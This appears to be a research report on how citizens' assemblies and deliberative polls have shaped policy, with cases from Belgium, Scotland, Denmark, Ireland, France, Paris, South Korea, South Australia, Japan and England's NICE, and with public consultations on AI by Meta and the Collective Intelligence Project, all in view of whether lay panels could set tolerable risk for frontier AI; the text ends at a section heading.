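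It had some reason to, since votes on separate statements can easily produce a list of short principles but not a long argument. A citizens' assembly could still have read a draft, questioned its authors and voted on the most contested passages, such as those on how far a model should defer to human oversight.

In 2023 Meta chose a format with more discussion, a deliberative poll held with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed how chatbots should behave. Majorities thought it acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to seem human, provided that users knew. Meta called this series of events Community Forums, and later held another on AI agents with people in different countries. It published the results but had not committed to following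 them. Conditional approval was a sensible answer, but it also suited Meta, which had asked about features it might want to offer.

### Catastrophic risk, a pause and numerical limits

None of the organisers asked their panels what probability of catastrophe society should tolerate. The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop, Snohomish County asked how its government should use it, and Meta asked about chatbots. The British panel was the best placed to take up the subject, because it had a wide mandate and met during a summit on the dangers of frontier AI. Its call for a global governing body is consistent with concern about dangers that cross borders, but people could want such a body for many other reasons.

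The Swiss case is more informative, because the members chose their own issues and the organisers had already surveyed the wider population. In that survey, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, a larger share than worried about job losses. When respondents picked up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 per cent of all answers, while unemployment and support for workers received 9 per cent. Yet the assembly made work one of its five issues and did not make loss of control a separate issue.

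The members' preamble described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously, but none of the 20 proposals specifies what those limits should be or who should enforce them. Members may have decided that Switzerland could do more about retraining than about the behaviour of models built in California. The speakers may also have influenced them, since the report's description of the talks mentions computing power, energy, data security and digital sovereignty but not loss of control. The process also narrowed the list from eight groups of issues to five and allowed only a few proposals for each.

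A pause or ban came up more than once, but the organisers could do little to accommodate it. Some Snohomish members said at the start that they did not want the county to use AI at all. Moralez said she joined hoping to "basically just stop everything", but came to understand that this was "completely not an option". Other members who found AI useful may have persuaded her. But the members had also learned on the first weekend that the county was already using Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates and a tool that suggests questions to emergency call operators. One of them asked why they were there. A panel that meets after a technology has been bought can set conditions on its use much more easily than it can reject it.

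The same thing happened with the environment. Jessica Rhodes, a behavioural specialist at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the effects of data centres and back to the official question. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their free time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. If members of a panel on frontier AI wanted to recommend a halt and their mandate did not mention one, they might also have to write the recommendation in their free time and ask for it to be added as an appendix.

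In its exercise with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project deleted the most direct objection, a participant's statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", before anyone could vote on it. Its published moderation rules excluded statements it could not act on, and it had designed the exercise to help choose safety tests. But if the aim is to learn what the public thinks about AI's risks, it is useful to know how many people would prefer no AI, even if a company won't act on that preference.

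Another statement, that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons", did stay in. It scored 35, the third-lowest of the 136. Participants chose between pairs of statements, so a low score means that they usually preferred the alternative, and they may still have agreed with the statement. Someone could also fear catastrophe but think that nuclear weapons were a poor guide to AI policy. The score therefore can't show whether Americans took extreme risks seriously in 2023. The ten statements about advanced AI, including fears that it might take over, had the sixth-highest average score of 15 categories. Among the categories that described a type of harm, only misuse and unreliable performance ranked higher.

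Snohomish County's assembly came closest to setting a numerical limit. One group proposed that the county should stop using an AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 per cent, and others preferred a limit closer to 5 per cent. People with no special training were therefore able to express their disagreement about risk tolerance in specific numbers. A single limit is difficult to set, however, because an error rate of 5 per cent might be fine for a tool that drafts routine emails and far too high for one that helps to handle emergency calls. Al Hleileh, a technology executive who spoke to the assembly, was struck that members asked whether a system could be wrong in a specific case and not only on average.

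The county would at least be able to enforce its limit. If staff checked 200 of a system's answers, they would expect to find about 10 mistakes at an error rate of 5 per cent and about 30 at 15 per cent, a difference large enough to tell the two rates apart easily. They could then switch the system off if it exceeded the limit, and the mistakes they had found would have done limited damage. A limit on the chance of a catastrophe could not be checked this way, because the only direct observation would be the catastrophe.

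## How much power have governments given citizens' assemblies?

Snohomish County promised its assembly only a reply, and most governments have offered about as much. A few have let citizens choose the subject, put an assembly's proposal to a referendum or promised in advance to act on its recommendations. No national government appears to have given an assembly the final decision. Paris came closest in 2024, when the city council adopted a bill that an assembly had helped write, but the council still had the final vote.

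The table ranks these arrangements by how much the authority commits itself to do.

| Power | What the authority owes the assembly | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nothing | Swiss assembly on AI, 2025 | The organisers published the proposals |
| Right to a reply | A public answer | Scotland's Climate Assembly, 2020–21 | Ministers replied, but policy did not change as a result |
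| Agenda-setting | A hearing on a subject that citizens chose | German-speaking Belgium, since 2019 | Politicians accepted eight of the first 45 recommendations unchanged |
| Route to a referendum | A public vote, either guaranteed or if parliament agrees | British Columbia, 2004; Ireland, 2016–17 | The reform failed in British Columbia and passed in Ireland |
| Advance promise | Action, or a vote on the proposals as written | French climate convention, 2019–20 | The government changed or dropped most proposals |
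| Binding decision | Compliance | No clear case | |

Assemblies with more formal power have not reliably had more influence. British Columbia guaranteed a referendum on its assembly's proposal, while Ireland's parliament could have ignored its assembly's recommendations on abortion, yet only Ireland changed its law.

### A right to an answer

A 2019 climate law required Scottish ministers to convene a citizens' assembly and respond to its report within six months. They responded, but *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy?* (Einhauser, 2025), a master's thesis, found that none of the assembly's recommendations had affected a policy decision, although most went further than existing policy. Einhauser interviewed and surveyed experts and compared policies from before and after the assembly to assess whether the government would have made the same decision on each recommendation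 without it. She attributes the lack of influence mainly to too little support from the body that commissioned the assembly, but also to the poor quality of some recommendations.

This test is demanding because a measure that ministers had already planned counts as no impact, even if they adopted it. It also relies on experts' guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Still, the case shows that a minister can meet a duty to reply just by describing what the government is already doing.

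Denmark has also returned to panels chosen by lot since it abolished the public Board of Technology. The climate ministry set up a 99-member assembly in 2020, and a national assembly on pig farming met in 2026. The pig farming assembly grew out of an animal welfare agreement in which a broad majority in parliament decided to involve citizens. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space*, the organisers invited 10,012 people and drew 36 of the 491 who volunteered, and 31 of the 36 took part regularly. They met five times between January and April, for about 32 hours in total. We Do Democracy and Democracy x ran the process independently of the ministry.

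The members' conclusions were drastic for a country with two pigs for every inhabitant. They wanted roughly three times as much space for each animal, a real end to tail docking, tougher inspections and no more exports of live pigs. They thought it would be appropriate to shrink conventional pig farming by 95 per cent if farmers did not change their methods. The 33 measures won 97 per cent support on average, and nobody wrote a minority report.

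At the report's presentation on 2 September, Christian Rabjerg Madsen, the minister for nature and animal welfare, said that politicians had a duty to listen. Lars Aagaard, who chairs parliament's environment and food committee, praised the assembly but doubted that Denmark should ban live exports completely. He called some of the proposals "pretty radical and categorical" and criticised the lack of a cost assessment. His complaint was reasonable, given that the industry's exports were worth 36.9 billion kroner in 2025, but a government that wants costed proposals has to fund that work, and the state had deliberately given the assembly little time and money.

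The proposals are not binding, but the ministry has promised to discuss the report with the parties to the 2024 agreement, to tell members within six months what has happened to their proposals, and to review progress after two years.

### Choosing the subject

The assemblies in Scotland and Denmark answered questions that politicians had chosen, but in German-speaking Belgium (Ostbelgien), citizens choose most of the questions. The region has about 80,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which created a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that the Council has 24 members, drawn by lot from people who have served on a citizens' panel. The Council picks the subject of each new panel, sets its size, and tracks what politicians do with its recommendations.

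*Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) follows the first two panels from start to finish. The public submitted 23 subjects. The Council discarded ten because they fell outside the region's powers or were too closely tied to one place or person. Each of the others needed 100 signatures, and only care work and inclusive education got them.

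Each panel presents its recommendations to the responsible ministers and parliamentary committee at a public meeting. Four to six weeks later the politicians say which they might carry out, and a year after that they report what they have done. Velghe, Gebauer and colleagues point out in *Sustaining Influence* that the politicians must either implement a recommendation or formally justify not doing so.

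The first two panels made 45 recommendations. Politicians accepted eight unchanged and supported 18 after altering them, including 11 that they altered so heavily that the purpose changed. They refused ten and said the other nine already existed. One of the heavily altered proposals would have let students move easily between several kinds of nursing course, to compete with training across the border in Germany. The politicians worried about quality and said they could not act without Belgium's other language communities. They offered instead to make access easier for people who already had vocational training in care.

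Gebauer and colleagues trace many of the failures to the panels' isolation. Officials and politicians contributed almost nothing during the deliberations, and nobody told the members what the region had the power to do or which policies it already had. Some members therefore spent their time asking for things that already existed. The Council has since decided to give each new panel an information brochure.

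Later panels seem to have done better. Carnegie UK credits the system with easier access to low-income housing, money to attract young people into nursing, and a ban on smartphones in schools. A panel proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later group argued for a total one, which took effect in 2025. School phone bans were spreading across Europe in those years, so the region might well have adopted one anyway.

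Parliament has meanwhile taken back some of the power to set the agenda. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one subject must now come from the parliamentary bureau, where the parties plan parliament's work. The politicians wanted advice on matters they were about to decide. The change should make the advice easier for them to use, but it also lets them keep the panels busy with subjects they find comfortable. Subjects suggested by the public, however, no longer need 100 signatures.

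### Referendums in British Columbia and Ireland

In 2003, before its citizens' assembly met, British Columbia's government promised a referendum on any new voting system the assembly proposed. The 160 members, nearly all chosen as one man and one woman from each electoral district, recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. In May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the change, including a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39 per cent supported it. Chwalisz, in *From Recommendations to Implementation*, notes that the proposal from Ontario's assembly on the same subject also fell short of the required threshold.

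Ireland's constitution had ruled out abortion in nearly all circumstances since 1983. In 2016 parliament asked an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge to consider the subject. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted said that abortion should be available for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government proposed an amendment, and 66.4 per cent of voters approved it in May 2018.

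Citizen Network's *Citizens' assemblies and deliberative democracy* says that grass-roots movements prompted the Irish assemblies that led to successful referendums. Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for years, and campaigners would have continued without an assembly. But the main parties had long avoided the subject, and a clear vote by ordinary people in the assembly gave party leaders a reason to think a liberal law could win a referendum. The assembly probably did more to bring the referendum forward than to decide its result.

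Voters can reject proposals that an assembly supports. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments, on the family and on care, that originated in a later assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so nobody knows whether voters would have rejected the original wording too.

### The French promise

President Emmanuel Macron made a bolder commitment to the French Citizens' Convention on Climate. In 2019 he asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent between 1990 and 2030. He promised to pass on their proposals "without filters". According to Carbone 4's *Climate law analysis*, this meant the proposals would go to a vote in parliament, a referendum or direct regulation, except for three that he could veto. The Convention approved 149 measures. Macron vetoed a motorway speed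 limit of 110 kilometres an hour, a 4 per cent tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble, and committed to the other 146.

He did not keep the promise. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government's climate bill contained fewer than half of the proposals. *Deliberating on climate action* (2021), by researchers who observed the debates, reports that technical and legal experts gave the members a great deal of help. The government could therefore hardly say that it had received only vague ideas. In March 2021 the researchers already considered the promise increasingly doubtful.

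Part of the promise was also outside Macron's control. The Convention wanted the constitution to commit France to protecting the environment. Macron agreed to a referendum, but both houses of parliament first had to approve the same text. The Senate insisted on weaker wording, and the government abandoned the referendum in 2021.

Estimates of how much of the Convention's work the state adopted differ. Carbone 4, a climate consultancy, found that the state had adopted 18 of the 149 proposals (12 per cent) as written, 105 in part and 26 not at all, which it considered far short of expectations. Four years after the climate law, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) concluded in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* that the Convention had influenced policy more than people generally assume. They counted 20 per cent of the recommendations as implemented and another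 51 per cent as implemented in modified form.

Carbone 4 calculated that 83 per cent of the proposals had at least some effect on policy, while the more favourable study, oddly, gives a lower figure of 71 per cent. The later team had more time to see what the government carried out, and each team had to decide how much of a proposal could be dropped before it no longer counted as partly adopted. DW's figure covers a single bill, so it excludes anything the government did by regulation.

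### Writing the bill together in Paris

The Paris Citizens' Assembly has 100 members chosen by lot, and the city council's rules make it a permanent body. It can submit resolutions and draft decisions to the council. Its second group of members, who served from July 2023 to June 2024, chose to work on "garden streets", which are roads converted into planted public spaces. The city's leaders also asked them to work on homelessness.

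The members started with 43 ideas on homelessness. Chwalisz describes three workshops at which they met politicians and civil servants to work out what the city was already doing, which ideas they could combine and what would have to change. The members unanimously approved the resulting bill of 20 measures, and the council adopted it in July 2024. Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext and promotes permanent assemblies, says this was the first time a major political body had directly passed legislation drafted by a citizens' assembly.

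A year later the city published its own account of what followed, *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (Ville de Paris, 2025). The city had clearly carried out some of the measures. Every district now had a committee where social workers and officials discussed individual homeless people, and these committees drew up plans for more than 200 cases in 2024. The city had also opened two more day centres for newly arrived migrants and created a grant of up to €500 for people living on the street.

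The city had scaled back other measures. The bill required it to plan at least 3,000 new places in shelters. The city's reply lists buildings it had opened or was about to open, including two for about 130 people in total, but doesn't say how many places it planned overall. The members had asked for a study that followed young people from age 17 to 25 as they left care. The city planned a quick study of people who had left a few months earlier, which it called a first step. The resolution on garden streets required at least half of each street's surface to be open, permeable ground. The city said only that it would "tend towards" 50 per cent, citing buried pipes, bus routes and access for fire engines.

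These problems are ordinary in running a city and affect the council's own policies too. But they show why a vote to adopt a citizens' bill is only partial evidence of the assembly's power. The council had bound itself to a text but could still decide how much of it to carry out. It deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to notice the gaps.

### Why counting adopted proposals misleads

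Researchers call what authorities do with a panel's recommendations "uptake", and the obvious measure is the share adopted. In the Belgian case, that share depends heavily on what counts as adoption. Politicians accepted 18 per cent of the 45 recommendations unchanged. The figure rises to 33 per cent if it includes those they altered slightly, and to 58 per cent if it also includes those they altered heavily. For six of the proposals that "already existed", politicians agreed to make the existing policy better known, and counting these as well gives 71 per cent. These figures all measure political support, not what the region later did.

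A larger problem is that a government may adopt a proposal because it already wanted the measure. Suppose an assembly makes 50 recommendations and the government adopts 30, of which it had already planned 24. Uptake is 60 per cent, but the assembly can have caused the adoption of at most six, or 12 per cent of its recommendations. If another assembly made ten recommendations and the government adopted two that it had not planned, uptake would be only 20 per cent, but the assembly's rate of influence would be higher.

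Denmark may soon provide an example. The new coalition government published its programme in June 2026, more than two months before the assembly on pig farming presented its report. 3tres3's *Denmark redefines the future of its pork production* (2026) says the programme's long-term aim is to raise pigs mainly for Denmark's own food system. pigua.info's *Denmark prepares radical reform of the pig sector* lists a ban on tail docking and fewer exports of piglets among the programme's measures. If these become law, anyone who simply counts the recommendations that became law will credit the assembly with them. The assembly's members had finished meeting in April, so the coalition parties could have heard their views, but the parties may also have reached the same view independently.

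Governments can also choose the proposals that suit them, which researchers call cherry-picking. The largest study of this examined 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities (Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith). Only some of these processes resembled citizens' assemblies. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that a proposal was less likely to survive if it was expensive or challenged what the municipality was already doing. In France, Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. Gebauer and colleagues could not tell whether politicians in Ostbelgien were cherry-picking, because the reasons politicians give publicly may not be their real ones.

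Counts also give every proposal equal weight. Macron's three vetoes covered only 2 per cent of the Convention's measures, but one of them, the speed limit, would have affected nearly every French driver. Counts also leave out what happened before the final list was drawn up. The Paris council adopted all 20 measures in the citizens' bill, but officials had already helped to reduce 43 ideas to those 20.

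A low count of adopted recommendations can also understate an assembly's influence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of the Convention's recommendations had not been part of established political debate before it met. Another party can put an idea the government rejected into its manifesto a few years later, when nobody is still tracking what happened to the recommendations.

The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* reports 716 deliberative processes in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, 148 of them in the last three years, of which 70 per cent were local or regional. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of processes that authorities had made permanent or recurring rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023. These figures show that governments increasingly like to hold assemblies, but not how often governments acted differently as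 a result. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, concludes that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence on policy, possibly because their recommendations are hard to fit into governments' ordinary procedures.

The French figure of 71 per cent and Scotland's zero can't be used to compare how well the two countries' assemblies work, because Averchenkova and colleagues asked what had happened to each proposal, while Einhauser asked whether it would have happened without the assembly. Einhauser's question is better for judging power, but it is much harder to answer.

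### What makes influence more likely

An assembly's recommendations are most likely to be carried out when its sponsor has the power to act on them. The Paris council could open a day centre by itself, but Ostbelgien could not redesign nurse training alone, and Macron could not order the Senate to amend the constitution. The sponsor also has to want recommendations. Einhauser's review of earlier research lists a strong political mandate and direct links to decision-makers among the conditions that seem to help, and Scotland's assembly appears to have lacked enough support from its government. The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from case studies, so nobody can say how much each one matters.

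Timing matters partly because governments change. Denmark's pig-farming assembly began under a minister from the liberal Venstre party and delivered its report to a Social Democrat. The new government was planning its own reforms, so the change may have helped. A government with opposite plans could have ignored the report. Ostbelgien reduces this risk by writing the process into law, so a new majority cannot simply let it lapse. Parliament can still amend the law, and has already done so.

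Public attention makes a recommendation harder for governments to ignore. A referendum guarantees that attention, because campaigners have to explain the proposal to all voters and newspapers have to cover it. Assemblies without a referendum depend much more on journalists and organised groups, as the Danish consensus conferences did. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), comparing the French and British climate assemblies, argued that such bodies need to create real debates across society to help with climate change. Attention can also hurt an assembly's chances, since opponents hear about its proposals too.

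The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation and new democratic institutions* recommends that authorities publicly commit to responding to recommendations or acting on them, and then report regularly on progress. Scotland's experience shows that a government can meet an obligation to respond without changing policy. The obligation is more useful when someone keeps asking questions after the first reply. In Ostbelgien, members of the Citizens' Council now meet ministers informally and sit in on committee meetings while politicians work on the recommendations, which goes beyond what the original law required. Velghe and colleagues think this helps politicians understand what the citizens meant. Members of the Danish assembly should hear by early March 2027 which of their 33 measures the politicians have taken up. The assembly has no permanent council to follow up, so members who dislike the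 answer will have to find their own way to object.

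## Have lay panels ever decided how much danger is acceptable?

Lay panels have judged whether a society should accept a particular danger, but none of the four described here set a numerical limit on risk. A South Korean panel in effect decided that the country should finish two nuclear reactors, and a South Australian jury rejected a nuclear waste site. A Japanese deliberative poll helped persuade the government to plan for an end to nuclear power, but the next government dropped the plan. In England, a standing panel advised on the values behind decisions about which medical treatments to fund.

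### South Korea's two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to stop the construction of Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two large reactors near Busan. Builders had already done about 30 per cent of the work, so cancellation would have been expensive and divisive. The government instead announced a public deliberation and said it would follow the result (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019, *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*). The reactors' owner suspended work for three months, at an expected cost of about 100 billion won, or $88 million (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

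An independent committee ran the process as a form of deliberative poll. It first surveyed 20,006 adults, of whom 5,981 were willing to take part, according to its official report, *Results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori Nuclear Reactors No. 5 & 6* (2017). It then drew 500 of them by lot, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. The opinion quota prevented either side from filling the panel with volunteers. The organisers of the Swiss assembly on AI did not report taking this precaution.

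Of the 500 people, 478 came to an orientation day in September and 471 stayed until the final vote. They received a 70-page sourcebook with four chapters. According to Participedia, the committee wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power, and each side in the dispute wrote one of the other two. Members also took an online course, then met for three days in October. Their average score on eight factual questions rose from 2.8 before they got the sourcebook to 4.8 after they studied it and 6.0 after the meeting.

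| Survey | Finish the reactors | Stop for good | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Start of the October meeting | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| End of the meeting | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | |

The lead for finishing the reactors grew from 9 to 19 points. Undecided members split fairly evenly and added less than four points. Most of the growth came from the few members who changed sides, with 5.3 per cent of the panel moving from stopping to finishing and only 2.2 per cent moving the other way. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, quotes the committee's head as saying that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. Support for finishing rose from 18 to 57 per cent among members in their 20s, but more than half of them had started out undecided, so many were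 forming an opinion for the first time.

Members who wanted to finish the reactors and those who wanted to stop building them both rated safety as highly important, averaging 6.6 and 6.8 on a seven-point scale. They differed more over a stable energy supply (6.6 against 5.9) and the cost of generating power (6.4 against 5.4). Asking members only whether safety mattered would have shown near-unanimous agreement but almost nothing about what they would give up to be safer.

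The committee recommended finishing the reactors but reducing the country's reliance on nuclear power. Of the panel members, 53.2 per cent wanted to reduce that reliance, 35.5 per cent wanted to maintain it and 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. Aju Daily reported that Moon had promised to respect any recommendation, and he did. He asked people who had voted for his pledge to accept the outcome too (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*). Nearly all the panel members, 93 per cent, had said they would respect a result they disagreed with.

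Moon could accept the verdict more easily because half of it supported his own policy. Kim and Bae, in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*, compare the case with one on the island of Jeju, where the authorities rejected a panel's conclusion about a new hospital. They find that the Shin-Gori verdict partly matched the government's goals and that deliberation was weaker in Jeju.

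The two recommendations had very different outcomes. The first of the reactors, since renamed Saeul 3, is now complete (Patel's *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* (2026)). But South Korea's current energy plan calls for two more large reactors and a smaller one by 2038, and in June 2026 the operator chose sites for them (World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026)). A new government can drop a general preference for less nuclear power more easily than it can undo a finished reactor. Public opinion may also have changed since 2017, and a panel that met once can't show whether it has.

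### South Australia's jury and the evidence it did not trust

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, advised South Australia to pursue a facility to store high-level nuclear waste from abroad. The state would take on a very long-lasting hazard in return for income. The government asked a citizens' jury of 50 people to identify the most important issues, and they chose safety, trust, community consent and economics. It then consulted about 50,000 people across the state and convened a second jury of more than 300.

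The second jury met for six days and heard from more than 100 witnesses, whom the jurors had helped choose. Two-thirds of the jurors did not want the waste "under any circumstances", according to The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017).

The premier, Jay Weatherill, told parliament that the jury's economic objections were mainly about trust. Jurors did not believe the royal commission's findings or the modelling behind them, and they doubted that any government could build and run the facility properly. They also gave great weight to Aboriginal South Australians' distrust, which stemmed from their history with the nuclear industry (Parliament of South Australia, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission*, 2016).

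This makes it hard to infer the jurors' risk tolerance from their verdict. A juror who thought the profits were exaggerated could reject the plan without being especially cautious, because even a small danger isn't worth accepting for money that may never arrive. Another might have believed every figure and still refused. The words "under any circumstances" suggest that many jurors would have refused even if they believed the figures, but a vote on the plan as a whole can't show how many.

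Distrust was also a reasonable ground for refusing. The safety estimates assumed that competent people would run the site for generations, and jurors could judge a government's record about as well as a nuclear engineer could. If they thought the operator might cut corners, they had reason to think the true risk was higher than the official estimate, even if the engineers' calculations were correct.

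Weatherill did not simply accept the verdict, which conflicted with a survey of 4,000 people in which 43 per cent favoured pursuing the facility and 37 per cent were against. He said that only a referendum could show public consent, and that the government would not change its policy or the law for now. Even if the main parties and then the voters supported the idea, the Aboriginal community at any proposed site would still have a veto.

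The opposition Liberal Party had withdrawn its support within a week of the jury's report, and Weatherill had always said that the project needed both main parties. A later speech recorded by the Parliament of South Australia (2017) criticised the government for leaving the state in "limbo" for six months. In June 2017 Weatherill abandoned the plan and the referendum. He told Richardson (2017), in *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*, that he did not regret relying on a jury. The jury very likely contributed to the plan's defeat, since the Liberals withdrew so soon after its verdict, but they might have withdrawn before long anyway.

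### Japan's poll after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 led Japan's government to review its energy policy from scratch. In the summer of 2012 it asked the public to consider three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15 per cent, or 20 to 25 per cent. The share in 2010 was 26 per cent (The Japan Times, 2012). The national debate included public hearings, written comments and a two-day deliberative poll of 285 randomly selected people. James Fishkin called the poll the first of its kind that any government had commissioned before a national decision.

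If the government chose the options so that people would settle on the middle one, as campaigners suspected, it did not succeed. Between the first telephone survey and the end of the discussions, support for 15 per cent slipped from 16.8 to 15.4 per cent, while support for zero rose from 32.6 to 46.7 per cent (*Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*). Support for the highest option stayed at 13 per cent, and about a quarter of the participants did not clearly favour any of the three.

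Participants rated safety the most important criterion before the discussions and gave it even more weight afterwards. Its average score rose from 8.88 to 9.27 out of 10, while the score for preventing global warming fell from 7.10 to 6.80, according to the Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. Yasunori Sone, the political scientist who led the organising committee, thought many participants remained unconvinced that nuclear plants were safe. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) reports that participants found no authority they could rely on, even among nuclear specialists. As in South Australia, participants who could not trust the estimates chose the option that depended on them least.

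The poll also helped the government interpret the other evidence. Nearly 90 per cent of the 89,124 written comments called for an end to nuclear power, but people who write to a government about reactors are rarely typical of the public. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White, 2015) explains that the poll carried weight because its organisers seemed independent and its participants were not self-selected. A review panel included supporters of the 15 per cent option who wanted a later phase-out in its count, and concluded that at least half of the public wanted a society that did not depend on nuclear power.

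In September 2012 a council of ministers adopted a strategy that aimed for zero nuclear power in the 2030s. An official who helped draft it told White that the government would have chosen 15 per cent without the national debate and the huge street protests that summer. White agrees, but the poll's effect cannot be isolated because the protests pushed in the same direction.

The full cabinet then weakened the commitment. In the wording White quotes, it promised only to take the strategy "into account" while reviewing policy "with flexibility", although *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* treats the decision as an endorsement. Industry had objected, as had Aomori, a prefecture that stored spent fuel and threatened to send it back to the power plants. The United States, France and Britain had also expressed concern. The American government worried about its own reactor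 makers, which relied on Japanese industry, and about Japan's stock of plutonium.

The government lost an election in December, three months after publishing the strategy. Exit polls showed that most voters still wanted to phase out nuclear power, but other issues decided their votes. The new government began another review and submitted no documents about the national debate to it. In its April 2014 energy plan, the government called nuclear power an "important base-load power source" and promised to reduce dependence on it "to the extent possible", without giving a figure.

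### The NICE Citizens Council

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service should fund. A new drug may prolong some patients' lives, but money spent on it can't pay for anyone else's care. Clinical trials and economic models can estimate how much benefit each option brings, but they can't show whether a year of life should count for more if the patient is a child or is close to death.

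NICE sought advice on such questions from a Citizens Council, a standing group of members of the public broadly representative of adults in the UK. NICE set the question, and members met for two days in front of public observers, heard experts with different views, worked through exercises and discussed their views. In May 2009, for example, NICE asked them which features of an innovation it should consider when judging a treatment's value, and passed their report to an expert studying the subject (NICE, *Innovation and Value*, 2009).

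The Council advised on general principles and had no role in deciding on particular drugs. iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016), a guide from an international network on health priorities, explains that the Council's conclusions went into a document called *Social value judgements* and, where appropriate, into NICE's methods. Expert committees then applied these principles when they assessed a treatment. NICE's board made the final decision on the principles. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* lists the Council's recommendations as one influence on the board, alongside government policy, research, consultations and committee members' experience.

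The board did not always agree with the Council. The "rule of rescue" is the strong impulse to save an identifiable person in danger, whatever it costs. Suppose a £300,000 drug would give one dying patient another year of good health, and the health service could gain a year of good health for other patients with every £20,000 it spent elsewhere. Buying the drug would gain one year and forgo 15. But the dying patient's family can talk to journalists, while nobody knows which other patients would lose out.

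The Council examined this impulse in NICE's *Rule of rescue* (2006), and most members wanted NICE to allow for it in exceptional cases. NICE refused to adopt the rule. The 2008 edition of *Social value judgements* argued that NICE also had to consider present and future patients who were anonymous and had nobody to speak for them. NICE does accept higher costs for some drugs for very rare diseases, which can have much the same effect, but it has not given the rule of rescue as its reason.

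NICE's refusal shows how limited the Council's power was. NICE chose the Council's questions and judged its answers, and the Council could not appeal. The decision itself is easy to defend, because two days with vivid cases could lead anyone to favour the patient they had heard about, and the board gave a public reason that critics could examine. NICE replaced *Social value judgements* in 2020, and its current procedures refer instead to NICE Listens, a programme of public dialogues. One of these, *Public dialogue on valuing health gains from treating severe conditions*, covered how much extra weight severe illness should get and how NICE might redesign its existing weighting.

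### Verdicts, principles and numbers

A yes-or-no verdict makes it easy to check whether a government complied, for example by seeing whether a reactor exists. But it gives little guidance about the next project, because it doesn't show how much danger the members would have accepted.

Suppose each Shin-Gori reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident each year and ran for 60 years. The chance of at least one such accident at the two reactors would be about 0.12 per cent, or one in 830. The panel's members might have tolerated ten times that risk to secure the electricity supply, or they might have believed that the real risk was far lower, so their vote would not show that they considered 0.12 per cent acceptable. To find out what risk they would accept, the organisers would have had to ask how they would vote at several levels of risk.

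Japan's options contained numbers, but these were for nuclear power's share of electricity, a poor measure of danger. A few old reactors on an active fault could be more dangerous than many new ones elsewhere. The NICE Citizens Council worked closest to a true numerical limit, since NICE long judged most treatments against a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for each year of good health gained. The Council advised on values that might justify exceptions but did not set the range.

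Kim and colleagues, who work at a South Korean nuclear engineering school, object to using public deliberation just to approve or reject a policy. They would rather governments looked for compromises in the opinions the two sides exchange. Shin-Gori's organisers did some of this by asking members what should happen if construction resumed. Members most often chose stricter safety standards, followed by more investment in renewable energy and a solution for spent fuel. A government can learn more about people's tolerance for risk from conditions like these than from a majority vote alone.

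Principles can guide many decisions, including ones nobody foresaw when the panel met, but they leave more discretion to the people who apply them. An expert committee could sincerely accept that severe illness deserves extra weight and still add too little weight to change any decision. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a reactor left unfinished.

A permanent body can return to a question when the facts change. The Japanese participants had gone home before the cabinet met, and no later government had to explain itself to them. The NICE Citizens Council was permanent but not independent, because NICE controlled its agenda and could replace it. Frontier AI developers may release several important models in a year, so a one-off verdict on a single model would soon be out of date. Standing principles would be more useful, provided someone outside the companies checked how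 the companies applied them.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI goes

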